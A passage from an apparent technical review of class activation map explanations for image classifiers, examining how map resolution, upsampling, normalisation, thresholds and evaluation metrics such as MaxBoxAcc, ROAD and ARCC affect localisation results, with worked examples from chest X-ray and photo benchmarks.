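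In *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions*, Yao, Prosky and colleagues (2018) kept their chest X-rays at 512 pixels and designed a network that merges coarse and fine layers into a 64 by 64 map. An ordinary layer with a stride of 32 would give a 16 by 16 map. They trained four networks with increasingly fine maps and showed the results for one X-ray, but gave no scores that isolate the effect of map resolution.

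Belharbi, Sarraf and colleagues (*F-CAM*, 2021) used a simulation to estimate how much accuracy is lost from a coarse grid alone. They took the true outlines of objects in OpenImages photographs, shrank them to the size of a coarse layer, enlarged them back to 224 pixels and compared them with the originals. The score measured how well the map's values separated object pixels from background pixels over all thresholds. Even these nearly perfect maps failed to recover the outlines, so Belharbi and colleagues call the coarse grid a major bottleneck. They treat the simulated scores as an upper limit for real maps at each stride. The limit is approximate, because a shrunken outline is not necessarily the best-scoring coarse map.

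Shrinking the mask loses the object's position within a cell. Suppose an object 16 pixels square lies inside a single cell 32 pixels square. If shrinking averages the pixels in each cell, the coarse mask has the same single non-zero cell wherever the object lies within it. After bilinear upsampling, the area above half the maximum is about 628 pixels, while the object covers 256. The IoU is 0.41 if the object is in the middle of the cell and 0.22 if it is in a corner.

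Belharbi and colleagues' remedy is a decoder, an extra network that learns to enlarge the map using the classifier's early layers and the colours in the image. With original CAM on bird photographs, it raised the average share of correctly placed boxes across three networks from 63.9% to 86.5%. Their classifiers already had 28 by 28 grids, so this gain did not come from compensating for a stride of 32. The decoder also learns to follow the edges of objects, so its map may fit the bird well even where the classifier did not use the bird's outline.

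*FeatUp* (2024) similarly enlarges a vision transformer's features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224 with a trained upsampler before making the CAM. Trained upsampling can add detail that plain interpolation cannot, but someone then has to check whether that detail reflects the classifier or the upsampler.

### Chest X-rays at five training sizes

In *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance*, Wollek, Hyska and colleagues (2023) trained DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet, at five input sizes. They used the 112,120 X-rays in ChestX-ray14, which the dataset's publishers had already reduced to 1024 pixels. Each network learned to detect 14 findings from labels for the whole image. To check the heatmaps, they used radiologists' boxes, which were available for eight of the findings on a small number of test images.

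For each annotated image, Wollek and colleagues made a Grad-CAM map, normalised it, kept the area above 0.5 and drew a box around every connected region. A box counted as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box was at least 0.1, a lenient criterion. With one true box per image, precision is 0 if no box matches and otherwise 1 divided by the number of boxes drawn. They also reported how often at least one box matched, ignoring any extra boxes.

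| Training size | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules: AUC | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.761 | 0.780 | 0.803 |
| Nodules: precision | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.326 |
| Nodules: images with a match | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| Enlarged hearts: AUC | 0.858 | 0.900 | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.908 |
| Enlarged hearts: precision | 0.114 | 0.804 | 0.946 | 0.792 | 0.242 |
| Enlarged hearts: images with a match | 64.3% | 85.7% | 96.4% | 96.4% | 53.6% |

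Nodules, which are small round spots in the lung, were the smallest annotated finding, and no map matched one until the training size reached 512 pixels. Enlarged hearts were the largest, and precision on them fell from 0.946 at 256 pixels to 0.242 at 1024, while the AUC barely changed. The average AUC over all 14 findings rose from 0.827 to 0.842 between those sizes.

The samples are small, with 18 nodules and 28 enlarged hearts. At 1024 pixels, 11 of the 18 nodules had a matching box (95% confidence interval about 36% to 83%). The difference from 0 out of 18 is still too large to be explained by chance in which images were chosen. Random variation in training is harder to rule out, because Wollek and colleagues report no repeated runs.

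The networks also differed in batch size, which was 64 for the smallest images, 12 for the largest and 16 for the rest, and in number of epochs, which varied because of early stopping. The shift of about 10 percentage points that Choe and colleagues found for these two settings is too small to explain a change from 0% to 61%, but it could account for some of the smaller differences between image sizes.

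Precision also falls when a map breaks into several pieces. For pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung, precision fell from 0.391 at 256 pixels to 0.198 at 1024. The share of images with a match rose slightly, from 50.0% to 55.6%, but the maps at 1024 pixels produced more boxes per image.

### Missing detail or too few cells

Wollek and colleagues conclude that small images force a network to learn spurious features, meaning cues that merely tend to accompany the disease. They cite the zero scores for nodules and their inspection of the maps, which were often bright in the wrong places at low resolution. They acknowledge that the IoU criterion penalises very large boxes, but do not calculate how much of the result this explains.

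The table gives rough estimates based on published box sizes and assumes a stride of 32. The average nodule box covers 5,527 square pixels of a 1024 × 1024 image, or 0.53% of its area, and the average heart box covers 184,134, or 17.6%. To match at an IoU of 0.1, a predicted box that contains the nodule box can have at most ten times its area, and a predicted box inside the heart box must cover at least a tenth of it.

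| Training size | 256 | 512 | 1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 |
| Cells filled by the average nodule box | 0.34 | 1.35 | 5.4 |
| Largest box that can match it, in cells | 3.4 | 13.5 | 54 |
| Cells filled by the average heart box | 11 | 45 | 180 |
| Smallest box that can match it, in cells | 1.1 | 4.5 | 18 |

The nodule fills more than the four cells that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues recommend only at 1024 pixels. At 256 pixels, a bright area two cells wide and two cells high is too large to match the nodule, even if it is centred on it. At 128 pixels, a single cell covers 6.3% of the image, so the best possible IoU for an average nodule is 0.08, and even a network that relied entirely on the nodule would score zero.

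The same arithmetic can explain the result for hearts. At 256 pixels, two bright cells anywhere inside the heart are enough for a match. At 1024, a bright region needs at least 18 cells, and smaller ones count as false detections. Wollek and colleagues saw that the high-resolution maps were bright in the right area but covered only parts of it. This partial coverage may reasonably reflect the evidence. Yao and colleagues explain that radiologists call a heart enlarged when it is at least half as wide as the chest, so its edges may matter more than its middle.

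Cedro and Chlebus likewise suggest that Grad-CAM's smooth, coarse maps may have an advantage on large annotated regions. They add that coarseness cannot explain all their results, because Feature Permutation is also coarse, scoring patches of 16 by 16 pixels, yet it changed little with pretraining while Grad-CAM changed considerably.

The calculation assumes a stride of 32, which may be wrong. Wollek and colleagues say only that they used the "penultimate layer", and some of their scores do not fit that stride. At 64 pixels, 7% of the maps for atelectasis (airless lung tissue) had a matching box, but the mean precision was 0.001. By the paper's definition, each matched image must then have had dozens of boxes, but a stride of 32 gives a 2 by 2 grid, which can produce at most two separate regions. Either the layer used for the maps had a much finer grid or the precision was calculated with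 a different formula. If the grid was finer, a shortage of cells is a weaker explanation for the zeros.

Even so, the results are poor evidence of spurious features. The average nodule box is about 74 pixels wide at an input size of 1024 pixels and 19 pixels wide at 256, so at 256 the nodule may be blurred but is still present. At 64 pixels the box is less than 5 pixels wide, yet the AUC of 0.669 is still well above chance, so it is more reasonable to suspect spurious features there. At either 256 or 64 pixels, the heatmaps can't show whether the predictions depend on spurious features if the heatmap cells are larger than the nodule.

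### Separating the two explanations

The easiest test, which needs no new training, is to average each 4 by 4 block of cells in the 1024-pixel network's maps to get an 8 by 8 grid, then score the maps again. If the nodule matches disappear, a coarse grid is enough to produce the zero matches seen at 256 pixels, regardless of what the smaller network relied on.

A fuller test would add a third network, whose activation maps have many cells but whose X-rays have little detail. Researchers would shrink every X-ray to 256 pixels, enlarge it to 1024, retrain on the enlarged images and compare this network with the other two.

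| Training images | Fine detail | Grid at stride 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | No | 8 × 8 |
| Shrunk to 256, then enlarged to 1024 | No | 32 × 32 |
| 1024 pixels | Yes | 32 × 32 |

If the maps from the shrunk-and-enlarged images match nodules about as often as those from the original 1024-pixel images, the coarse grid was the main problem. If they match almost none, the main problem was the missing detail. All three networks should use the same batch size, and each should be trained with several seeds. Their AUCs also need checking, because enlarging an image changes the size of a nodule relative to the pretrained filters, which may alter the classifier as well as the map.

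A failure on the shrunk-and-enlarged images would not prove that the network relies on spurious features. To test whether it does, researchers could cover the nodule and measure how far the nodule score falls.

*Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) compares networks with brain recordings and includes a shrink-and-enlarge control. The networks had trained on 32-pixel images and then processed pictures at up to 224 pixels. At 224 pixels, an untrained network matched recordings from the first visual area of the brain better than a trained one, with a correlation 0.030 higher. When Leutenegger shrank the pictures to 32 pixels before enlarging them, the difference was 0.035, so it did not depend on the extra detail. According to a revision note, the effect of input size almost disappears when the networks' units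 are standardised. The control is therefore more useful as a guide than the result, and it avoids retraining, but applying it to heatmaps would mean explaining a network on blurred images unlike those it had learned from.

### Newer results with small inputs

Researchers still commonly make small maps. *CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) uses heatmaps of 224 by 224 pixels from the last layer, which has a 7 by 7 grid. Whether that grid is adequate depends on the finding. In Wollek and colleagues' sample, the average pneumonia box would fill 7.5 cells, and the average nodule box would fill 0.26 of a cell.

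*MalariAI* (2026), a study of malaria-infected blood cells, is an extreme case, with input images only 64 pixels wide. This left a grid of about 2 by 2 at the classifier's last layer, where Grad-CAM++ put no more of its heat inside the annotated boxes than chance would. Of the earlier layers tested in the same trained classifier, only one clearly beat chance. It had a 4 by 4 grid, but the layer one block earlier had the same grid and did not clearly beat chance, so grid size was not the only factor.

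Statheros, Wang and Klein (2025) provide the best evidence that small inputs can work. In *CLARiTy*, they trained a vision transformer on the same X-ray collection that Wollek and colleagues used, at 224 and at 512 pixels. The 16-pixel patches gave grids of 14 by 14 and 32 by 32. The larger input did not help on average. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, predicted boxes matched 30.3% of true boxes at 224 pixels and 29.5% at 512. For nodules, the 224-pixel network matched 15.4%, under a much stricter criterion than Wollek and colleagues used.

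A 224-pixel image therefore keeps enough information to locate some nodules, but this doesn't show that the 256-pixel DenseNet used it. Statheros and colleagues read their maps from the transformer's attention rather than from a CAM, and trained an additional part of the network on outlines of the lungs, heart and other anatomy to remove the background. They also fitted the rule for drawing boxes separately for each finding and input size, whereas Wollek and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 throughout. That fixed threshold may explain part of the difference they found between input sizes.

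### Enlarging the image only for the explanation

Networks that end in GAP accept images of many sizes, because the mean of a feature map is one number however many cells the map has. Enlarging an image therefore gives a finer class activation map without retraining. For classifiers of facial attributes, *FaceX* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) suggests enlarging test images to a size such as 512 by 512, even if the network was trained on smaller ones, but it reports no comparison of maps at the two sizes.

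Jalwana and colleagues developed the idea into a method. CAMERAS feeds the network progressively larger copies of an image, from 224 up to about 1,000 pixels, and discards any copy that changes the predicted class. For each remaining copy, it takes the feature maps and gradients at the last convolutional layer and upsamples both to the original image size. It then averages each over the copies and combines them:

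$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar g^k\odot\bar A^k\Big).$$

Here $\bar A^k$ and $\bar g^k$ are the averaged feature map and gradient of channel $k$, and $\odot$ multiplies them cell by cell. The experiments used seven steps of enlargement, and the results stopped improving at around 1,000 pixels.

| Pointing game | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| PASCAL VOC 2007, CAMERAS | 86.2% | 94.2% |
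| COCO, Grad-CAM | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| COCO, CAMERAS | 55.4% | 69.9% |

CAMERAS also replaces Grad-CAM's single weight per channel with a separate weight for each cell. At a layer that feeds GAP directly, this change makes no difference, and the formula reduces to an average of the original CAMs from the different copies. If Jalwana and colleagues computed their maps at such a layer and differentiated the logit, the gain on ResNet-50 must come from the enlarged copies and the averaging, not from the per-cell weights. On VGG16, CAMERAS made little difference.

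They also argue that larger copies can only make the map more accurate, because interpolation from a finer grid loses less. This would be true if every grid sampled the same underlying map, but the network computes new feature maps for each copy, and its filters may respond differently to a dog that is four times as wide. Discarding copies that change the prediction removes the worst cases, but the network can make the same prediction from different evidence, so the remaining copies may still produce different maps.

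Suppose a face classifier trained at 224 pixels has one channel for eyes and one for skin texture (the numbers here are invented). At 224 pixels, the eyes add 4 to the logit and the skin adds 1. At 512, the eyes are more than twice as wide as those in the training images, so their contribution falls to 1, while the skin still adds 1. The prediction may stay the same, but the eyes' share of the logit drops from 80% to 50%. The finer map at 512 pixels correctly reflects how the network processed the larger image, but the decision at 224 pixels relied much more on the eyes.

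The safer default is to explain a network with the input size and preprocessing it uses in practice. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used the same preprocessing for each classifier's maps as for its training. For the brain scans, this included cropping each image to the brain, which makes a tumour fill more cells without a larger input. They applied the same crop to the tumour outlines and checked that it removed no tumour pixels. Any crop used for the maps should also be used in training, because a tighter crop at explanation time also changes the scale of everything in the input.

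Anyone who enlarges an image for the explanation should record the logits at both sizes and compare the maps on the same grid. With a stride of 32, a 448-pixel copy gives a 14 by 14 map. Averaging each 2 by 2 block reduces it to 7 by 7, the same size as the map from the 224-pixel image. If these two maps differ substantially, the 14 by 14 map does not show the original decision in finer detail.

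## Normalising, thresholding and scoring the map

After choosing a layer and a weighting rule, researchers still have to scale the map's values and, if they want a box, pick a threshold. These choices can determine which heatmap method appears best.

### Scaling each map separately

Raw maps from different images can have very different ranges, so researchers usually rescale each map separately. Max normalisation divides every value by the largest one. Min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value first, so the result always runs from 0 to 1:

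$$\bar s_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\max s},\qquad \hat s_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\min s}{\max s-\min s}.$$

The table applies both rules to four invented maps of four cells each.

| Map | Raw values | After max | After min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 |
| Weak | 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.1 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 |
| Nearly flat | 9, 9.2, 9.6, 10 | 0.9, 0.92, 0.96, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1 |
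| Partly negative | −10, 0, 4, 10 | −1, 0, 0.4, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.7, 1 |

Both rules make the weak map identical to one with values a hundred times larger. Min-max scaling also stretches the nearly flat map to the full range, so its first cell becomes zero despite having 90% of the brightest cell's value. In the partly negative map, the second cell adds nothing to the class score, yet min-max scaling gives it half the maximum brightness. This can happen with original CAM, which keeps negative values. Grad-CAM's ReLU removes them, so the two rules agree whenever at least one cell ends up at zero.

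To compare the strength of two maps, divide both by the same number.

Published papers normalise maps in different ways. According to Choe and colleagues, the original CAM used max normalisation. The paper on CutMix, a training method that pastes patches from one image into another, describes max normalisation with a threshold of 0.15, but its code uses min-max normalisation.

### Two thresholds, two boxes

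Suppose a normalised map has a single row of ten cells.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Kept at 0.2 | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Kept at 0.5 | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |

A threshold of 0.2 gives a box seven cells long, and a threshold of 0.5 gives one three cells long. If the object fills cells 4 to 6, the short box matches it exactly, while the long one has an IoU of 3/7, or 0.43, which fails the usual criterion of 0.5. If the object fills cells 2 to 8, the two scores are reversed.

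Choe and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold is misleading because the best one depends heavily on the data and the network. They compared the distributions of map values and found that OpenImages photographs tended to give maps with sharper peaks than the other datasets. Among heatmap methods, ACoL, which hides the brightest region during training so that the network learns from the rest of the object, tended to give flatter maps. At a threshold of 0.2, more cells in a flatter map pass and the box is larger, even if the cells rank in the same order. A method can therefore seem to find more of an object only because its values are more evenly spread.

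Their remedy is to score each method at its own best threshold. Write $s^{(n)}$ for the map of image $n$, $B^{(n)}$ for the true box and $\tau$ for the threshold. Then

$$\text{BoxAcc}(\tau)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\text{IoU}\big(\text{box}(s^{(n)},\tau),B^{(n)}\big)\ge 0.5\Big],\qquad \text{MaxBoxAcc}=\max_\tau\,\text{BoxAcc}(\tau).$$

BoxAcc is the share of images with a good enough box, and MaxBoxAcc is the highest BoxAcc that any single threshold achieves over the whole dataset. The maps are always for the correct class, so misclassifications do not count against a method.

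Suppose two images both give the ten-cell map, but the object fills cells 4 to 6 in one and cells 2 to 8 in the other. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5 each score 50%. A threshold of 0.4 keeps cells 4 to 7, which gives IoUs of 0.75 and 0.57, so MaxBoxAcc is 100%.

For datasets with object outlines, Choe and colleagues use pixel average precision (PxAP). At each threshold, precision is the share of kept pixels that lie on an object, and recall is the share of object pixels kept, both pooled over all images. Going from the highest threshold to the lowest,

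$$\text{PxAP}=\sum_l \text{Precision}(\tau_l)\,\big(\text{Recall}(\tau_l)-\text{Recall}(\tau_{l-1})\big).$$

The two-image example has a PxAP of 0.90. Each map on its own would score 1, because all its object cells are brighter than all its background cells. The pooled score is lower because the cells with values of 0.3 and 0.4 belong to the object in one image and to the background in the other.

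MaxBoxAcc uses the annotations to find the best threshold, so it overstates the accuracy a user without annotations can expect. It still compares maps more fairly than a threshold that happens to suit one method. Choe and colleagues later recommended a revised version, MaxBoxAccV2, which averages the results for IoU criteria of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also uses the boxes around all connected regions, whereas the original uses only the largest region.

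The original Grad-CAM++ results show how much a shared threshold can matter. Chattopadhay and colleagues measured IoU on PASCAL VOC 2012 with a VGG-16 network, applying the same threshold to Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ in each comparison.

| Threshold | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM grows with the threshold, which the Grad-CAM++ paper attributes to Grad-CAM's lower values over the objects. But if each method uses the best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.38 and Grad-CAM scores 0.33. This gap of 0.05 is less than half the gap at a threshold of 0.5.

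### When IoU and lift disagree

On the PASCAL VOC photographs, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues got nearly opposite rankings from two localisation scores. They measured IoU at half the map's maximum.

| Method | Mean IoU | Median lift |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.75% | 1.40 |
| LayerCAM | 39.77% | 1.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 37.75% | 1.53 |
| HiResCAM | 34.81% | 1.63 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, single layer | 29.01% | 1.72 |
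| SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | 26.10% | 1.71 |

Grad-CAM++ has the highest IoU and almost the lowest lift, while the fused map has the lowest IoU and almost the highest lift. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the reversal to object size. The annotated boxes cover 44.4% of the image on average, and a compact map cannot overlap much of such a large box.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose one map spreads its heat evenly over 10% of the image and another over 75%, and each heated area either lies entirely inside the object or completely covers it.

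| | Compact map (10%) | Broad map (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object fills 44%: IoU | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Object fills 44%: lift | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Object fills 5%: IoU | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Object fills 5%: lift | 10 | 1.3 |

For the large object, the broad map has the higher IoU because it covers the whole object, while the compact map has the higher lift because none of its heat falls outside it. For the small object, the compact map has the higher IoU and lift.

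The IoU scores on these photographs also need a baseline. Marking the entire image as the object gives an IoU equal to the object's share of the image, which averages 44.4%. This is higher than any method's score in the table, so a high IoU on this dataset is weak evidence that a map has found the object.

Lift has the opposite bias. A map with one bright cell inside a large object gets the maximum lift, even though it doesn't show the object's extent. Lift is suitable for checking whether the heat falls on the object at all, while outlining objects calls for IoU.

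For the 186 photographs in which the object fills less than 10% of the image, the order is different and also depends on the threshold.

| Mean IoU, small objects | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, fused | 29.5% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| HiResCAM | 26.8% | 32.6% | 27.9% |
| LayerCAM | 19.8% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 15.9% | 25.4% | 28.9% |

The fused map scores best at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but worst of these four at 0.7. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that such a high threshold leaves only the area next to the peak, which is too small to cover the box. If each method uses its best threshold, as Choe and colleagues recommend, the top three scores are practically tied at 33.3%, 32.7% and 32.6%. Grad-CAM++ and the fused map therefore do change order for small objects, but these results do not establish a clear winner.

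### Why a faithful map can miss the object

Even with the best threshold, a map that correctly shows what a classifier uses may not match the object. Choe and colleagues give the example of ducks, which people usually photograph on water, so a patch of water may be stronger evidence for "duck" than a patch showing a duck's feet. Suppose an accurate map gives the head 0.9, the water 0.6 and the feet 0.3. Any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. Choe and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever some part of the background is better evidence for the class than some part of the object. They suggest changing the training data, for example by adding pictures of water without ducks.

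Domeniconi and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which every X-ray with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A classifier could learn to rely only on the cross. The correct heatmap would then mark the cross, but a radiologist would judge it a failure and its localisation score would be low.

A near-zero localisation score can mean that the heatmap is wrong or that the classifier relies on something else, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The near-zero scores that Cedro and Chlebus found for collapsed lungs may be an example.

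### Deletion, insertion and average drop

Faithfulness scores avoid annotations by changing the image and measuring how the network responds. *RISE* (2018) introduced two widely used ones, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels from the image, starting with the brightest on the map, and records the class probability along the way. The probability drops early if the map highlights the pixels that matter most to the prediction, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion adds the pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image, and a larger area is better.

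For example, suppose the class probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as the software removes each successive quarter of the pixels. The deletion score is then about 0.23. With a worse map, the probability might fall to 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, for a score of about 0.54.

Both tests give the network images unlike any in its training data, so the probability may fall because the image looks strange rather than because it has lost evidence. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black one. The paper also compared maps with different grid sizes on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Finer grids gave better deletion scores and coarser grids gave better insertion scores, so the choice of score can favour a particular resolution.

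That pattern does not always hold. On 180 brain scans, adding a finer layer to SVD-Fusion CAM worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510 and left insertion almost unchanged. On 180 photographs, it improved both scores slightly. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that deletion guided by a finely structured map removes scattered pixels, which damages a scan less than removing one solid patch. They also trust deletion less on scans because the altered images look so unfamiliar. That concern is reasonable, but it also applies to insertion, where their method did well.

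Average drop, which Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced, tests the whole map at once. The software multiplies the image by the normalised map, so that dark areas of the map black out the picture, and runs the network on the result. If $Y_i$ is the class probability for the full image $i$ and $O_i$ the probability for the masked one,

$$\text{Average drop}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\,Y_i-O_i)}{Y_i}.$$

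A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and a smaller drop is better. Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with $O_i$ in the denominator, which would make the same fall a drop of 100% and a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 a drop of 300%. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reproducing their scores should check the code.

Average drop also depends on normalisation. Max scaling of the nearly flat map above keeps every pixel at 90% or more of its brightness, so the network receives almost the whole picture. Min-max scaling blacks out a quarter of it. Deletion and insertion avoid this problem because they use only the map's ranking of the pixels, which neither scaling rule changes.

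### Nearly constant maps that score well

A more basic flaw in average drop is that it rewards maps for showing more of the image. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with Fake-CAM, a deliberately useless map that is 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel. Over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 was 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM and 66.42% for Grad-CAM.

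Poppi and colleagues therefore combined average drop with two other measures. Complexity is the map's mean brightness. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a second map made after masking the image with the first, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean

$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1{\text{coherency}}+\dfrac1{1-\text{complexity}}+\dfrac1{1-\text{average drop}}}.$$

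A harmonic mean is close to zero if any of its parts is, so Fake-CAM, with a complexity of almost 1, scored only 0.01%.

Domeniconi and colleagues got around this with HalfCAM, a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Masking with HalfCAM only darkens the picture, which networks usually still recognise. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, its average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods. HalfCAM is the same for every image, so its coherency is 1, and its complexity is 0.5. If the average drop is close to zero, ADCC is therefore about 3/(1 + 2 + 1), or 75%. Poppi and colleagues had measured an ADCC of 53.5% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and 75.3% on ResNet-50.

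The proposed replacement uses ROAD, the score that Kaczmarek and colleagues applied layer by layer. For each fraction $k$ of the pixels, the software makes one copy of the image without the map's brightest pixels and another without its dimmest, filling the gaps with noisy averages of neighbouring pixels. Domeniconi and colleagues use fractions of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%:

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac14\sum_k\Big(f_c\big(X_k^{\text{dimmest removed}}\big)-f_c\big(X_k^{\text{brightest removed}}\big)\Big).$$

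Higher is better, and HalfCAM scores low because nearly all its pixels are tied, so their order is arbitrary.

The fill-in step is meant to keep the altered images realistic. An older approach, ROAR, handles unfamiliar images by retraining the network on them, which takes a lot of computation. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), which introduced ROAD, found that ROAD's fill-in made retraining largely unnecessary. The rankings of methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first.

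ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so it cannot tell a compact map from a broad one that ranks them identically. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power of one eighth, which brightened most of the map, and its ROAD score stayed at 0.71. They therefore put ROAD in place of average drop in the ADCC formula:

$$\text{ARCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac1{\text{coherency}}+\dfrac1{1-\text{complexity}}+\dfrac1{\text{ROAD}}}.$$

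ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the brightened map, and it gave low scores to all the trivial maps.

To test whether ARCC also gives good maps high scores, Domeniconi and colleagues built a dataset in which the right answer should be known. Each image shows a circle, square or triangle, filled or empty, on a background from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so a background cannot reveal the class, and the networks reached about 99% accuracy. The researchers ran ten explanation methods on four networks and measured how well each score correlated with the maps' similarity to the true shapes. ARCC had the highest correlation. On FunnyBirds, an artificial dataset of birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. Average drop did worst on both datasets.

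This is good evidence against average drop but weaker evidence for ARCC. A network can recognise a triangle from its corners, so an accurate map may cover only part of the shape, while the comparison favours maps that cover all of it. The shapes are also often small, which favours ARCC because it penalises bright area. If an object fills 5% of the image and the network uses all of it, a map that marks exactly the object can reach an ARCC of 0.98. If the object fills 80%, complexity limits such a map to 0.43, even with perfect coherency and ROAD. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes.

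### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the weight-randomisation check that Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues later ran on their brain-scan classifier. The check needs no annotations or altered images. The full version randomises the weights in stages, from the output back towards the input, and compares the maps at each stage. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

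Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive gradients back to individual pixels, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods' maps together. The maps that failed still looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that looking at maps is a poor way to judge whether they depend on the model.

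The result can depend on the similarity measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps on the Inception v3 network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. SSIM is biased towards coarse, smooth maps, so rank correlation is more informative here.

On the brain scans, randomising only the final layer left Eigen-CAM's maps unchanged (a correlation of 1.000), as expected, because the method does not use the class. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues also randomised earlier layers, the correlations for most gradient-based methods fell to between 0.26 and 0.36, and the differences between these methods were smaller than the variation between random draws. The check therefore identified methods that barely depend on the classifier, but could not rank the rest.

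Passing the check does not show that a map is correct. A program that used the network's weights to generate random noise would pass easily, because new weights would give new noise. Grad-CAM passes, yet when applied to Taimeskhanov and colleagues' modified VGG16, it highlighted the strip of the image that could not affect the network. Adebayo and colleagues present the check as a way to rule out methods for certain tasks, not as a way to judge the methods that pass.

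Failing the check is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. In a picture with one object on a plain background, even a random network responds mainly to the object, so the map may barely change. The paper used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's output and passed this modified check.

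## Comparing methods without comparing their settings

A paper that introduces a new heatmap method usually includes a table in which it beats older ones. The method's developers chose the settings for every row, and they know their own method best. If they read their own map from a 14 by 14 layer and an older method's from a 7 by 7 layer, only their method benefits from the finer grid. Their method can also score higher if only it gets a checkpoint that happens to localise well, a larger input image or a threshold that suits its map's spread of values. The older method might have gained just as much from the same settings.

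If developers try 30 settings for their own method and only one for a rival, their method will usually score higher even when the two are equally good, just as the best of 50 noisy checkpoints looks better than a typical one.

### Six localisation methods with equal tuning

Choe and colleagues tested how much of the reported progress in localisation remains when every method is treated the same way. Methods published after the original CAM had raised top-1 localisation from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB's bird photographs, and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. The five newer methods in the test still compute the map as the original CAM does, but they change how the network trains so that the map covers more of the object.

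The test used three networks (VGG, InceptionV3 and ResNet-50) and three datasets (ImageNet, CUB and OpenImages). For each method on each of the nine combinations, the team trained a network with each of 30 random settings, kept the one that localised best on a separate set of annotated images, and scored it on the test images. The separate set had 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. The settings always included the learning rate and the map width (14 or 28 cells), and the newer methods added their own. The whole test took about 9,000 hours of GPU time, even though the ImageNet search used only a tenth of the training images.

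Choe and colleagues scored the methods three times. The first scores use the checkpoint that localised best and either MaxBoxAcc or PxAP. The revised scores use the final checkpoint and, for boxes, MaxBoxAccV2. For the journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), they also replaced the boxes on CUB with outlines and averaged the pixel scores over classes. Each figure below is an average over the nine combinations.

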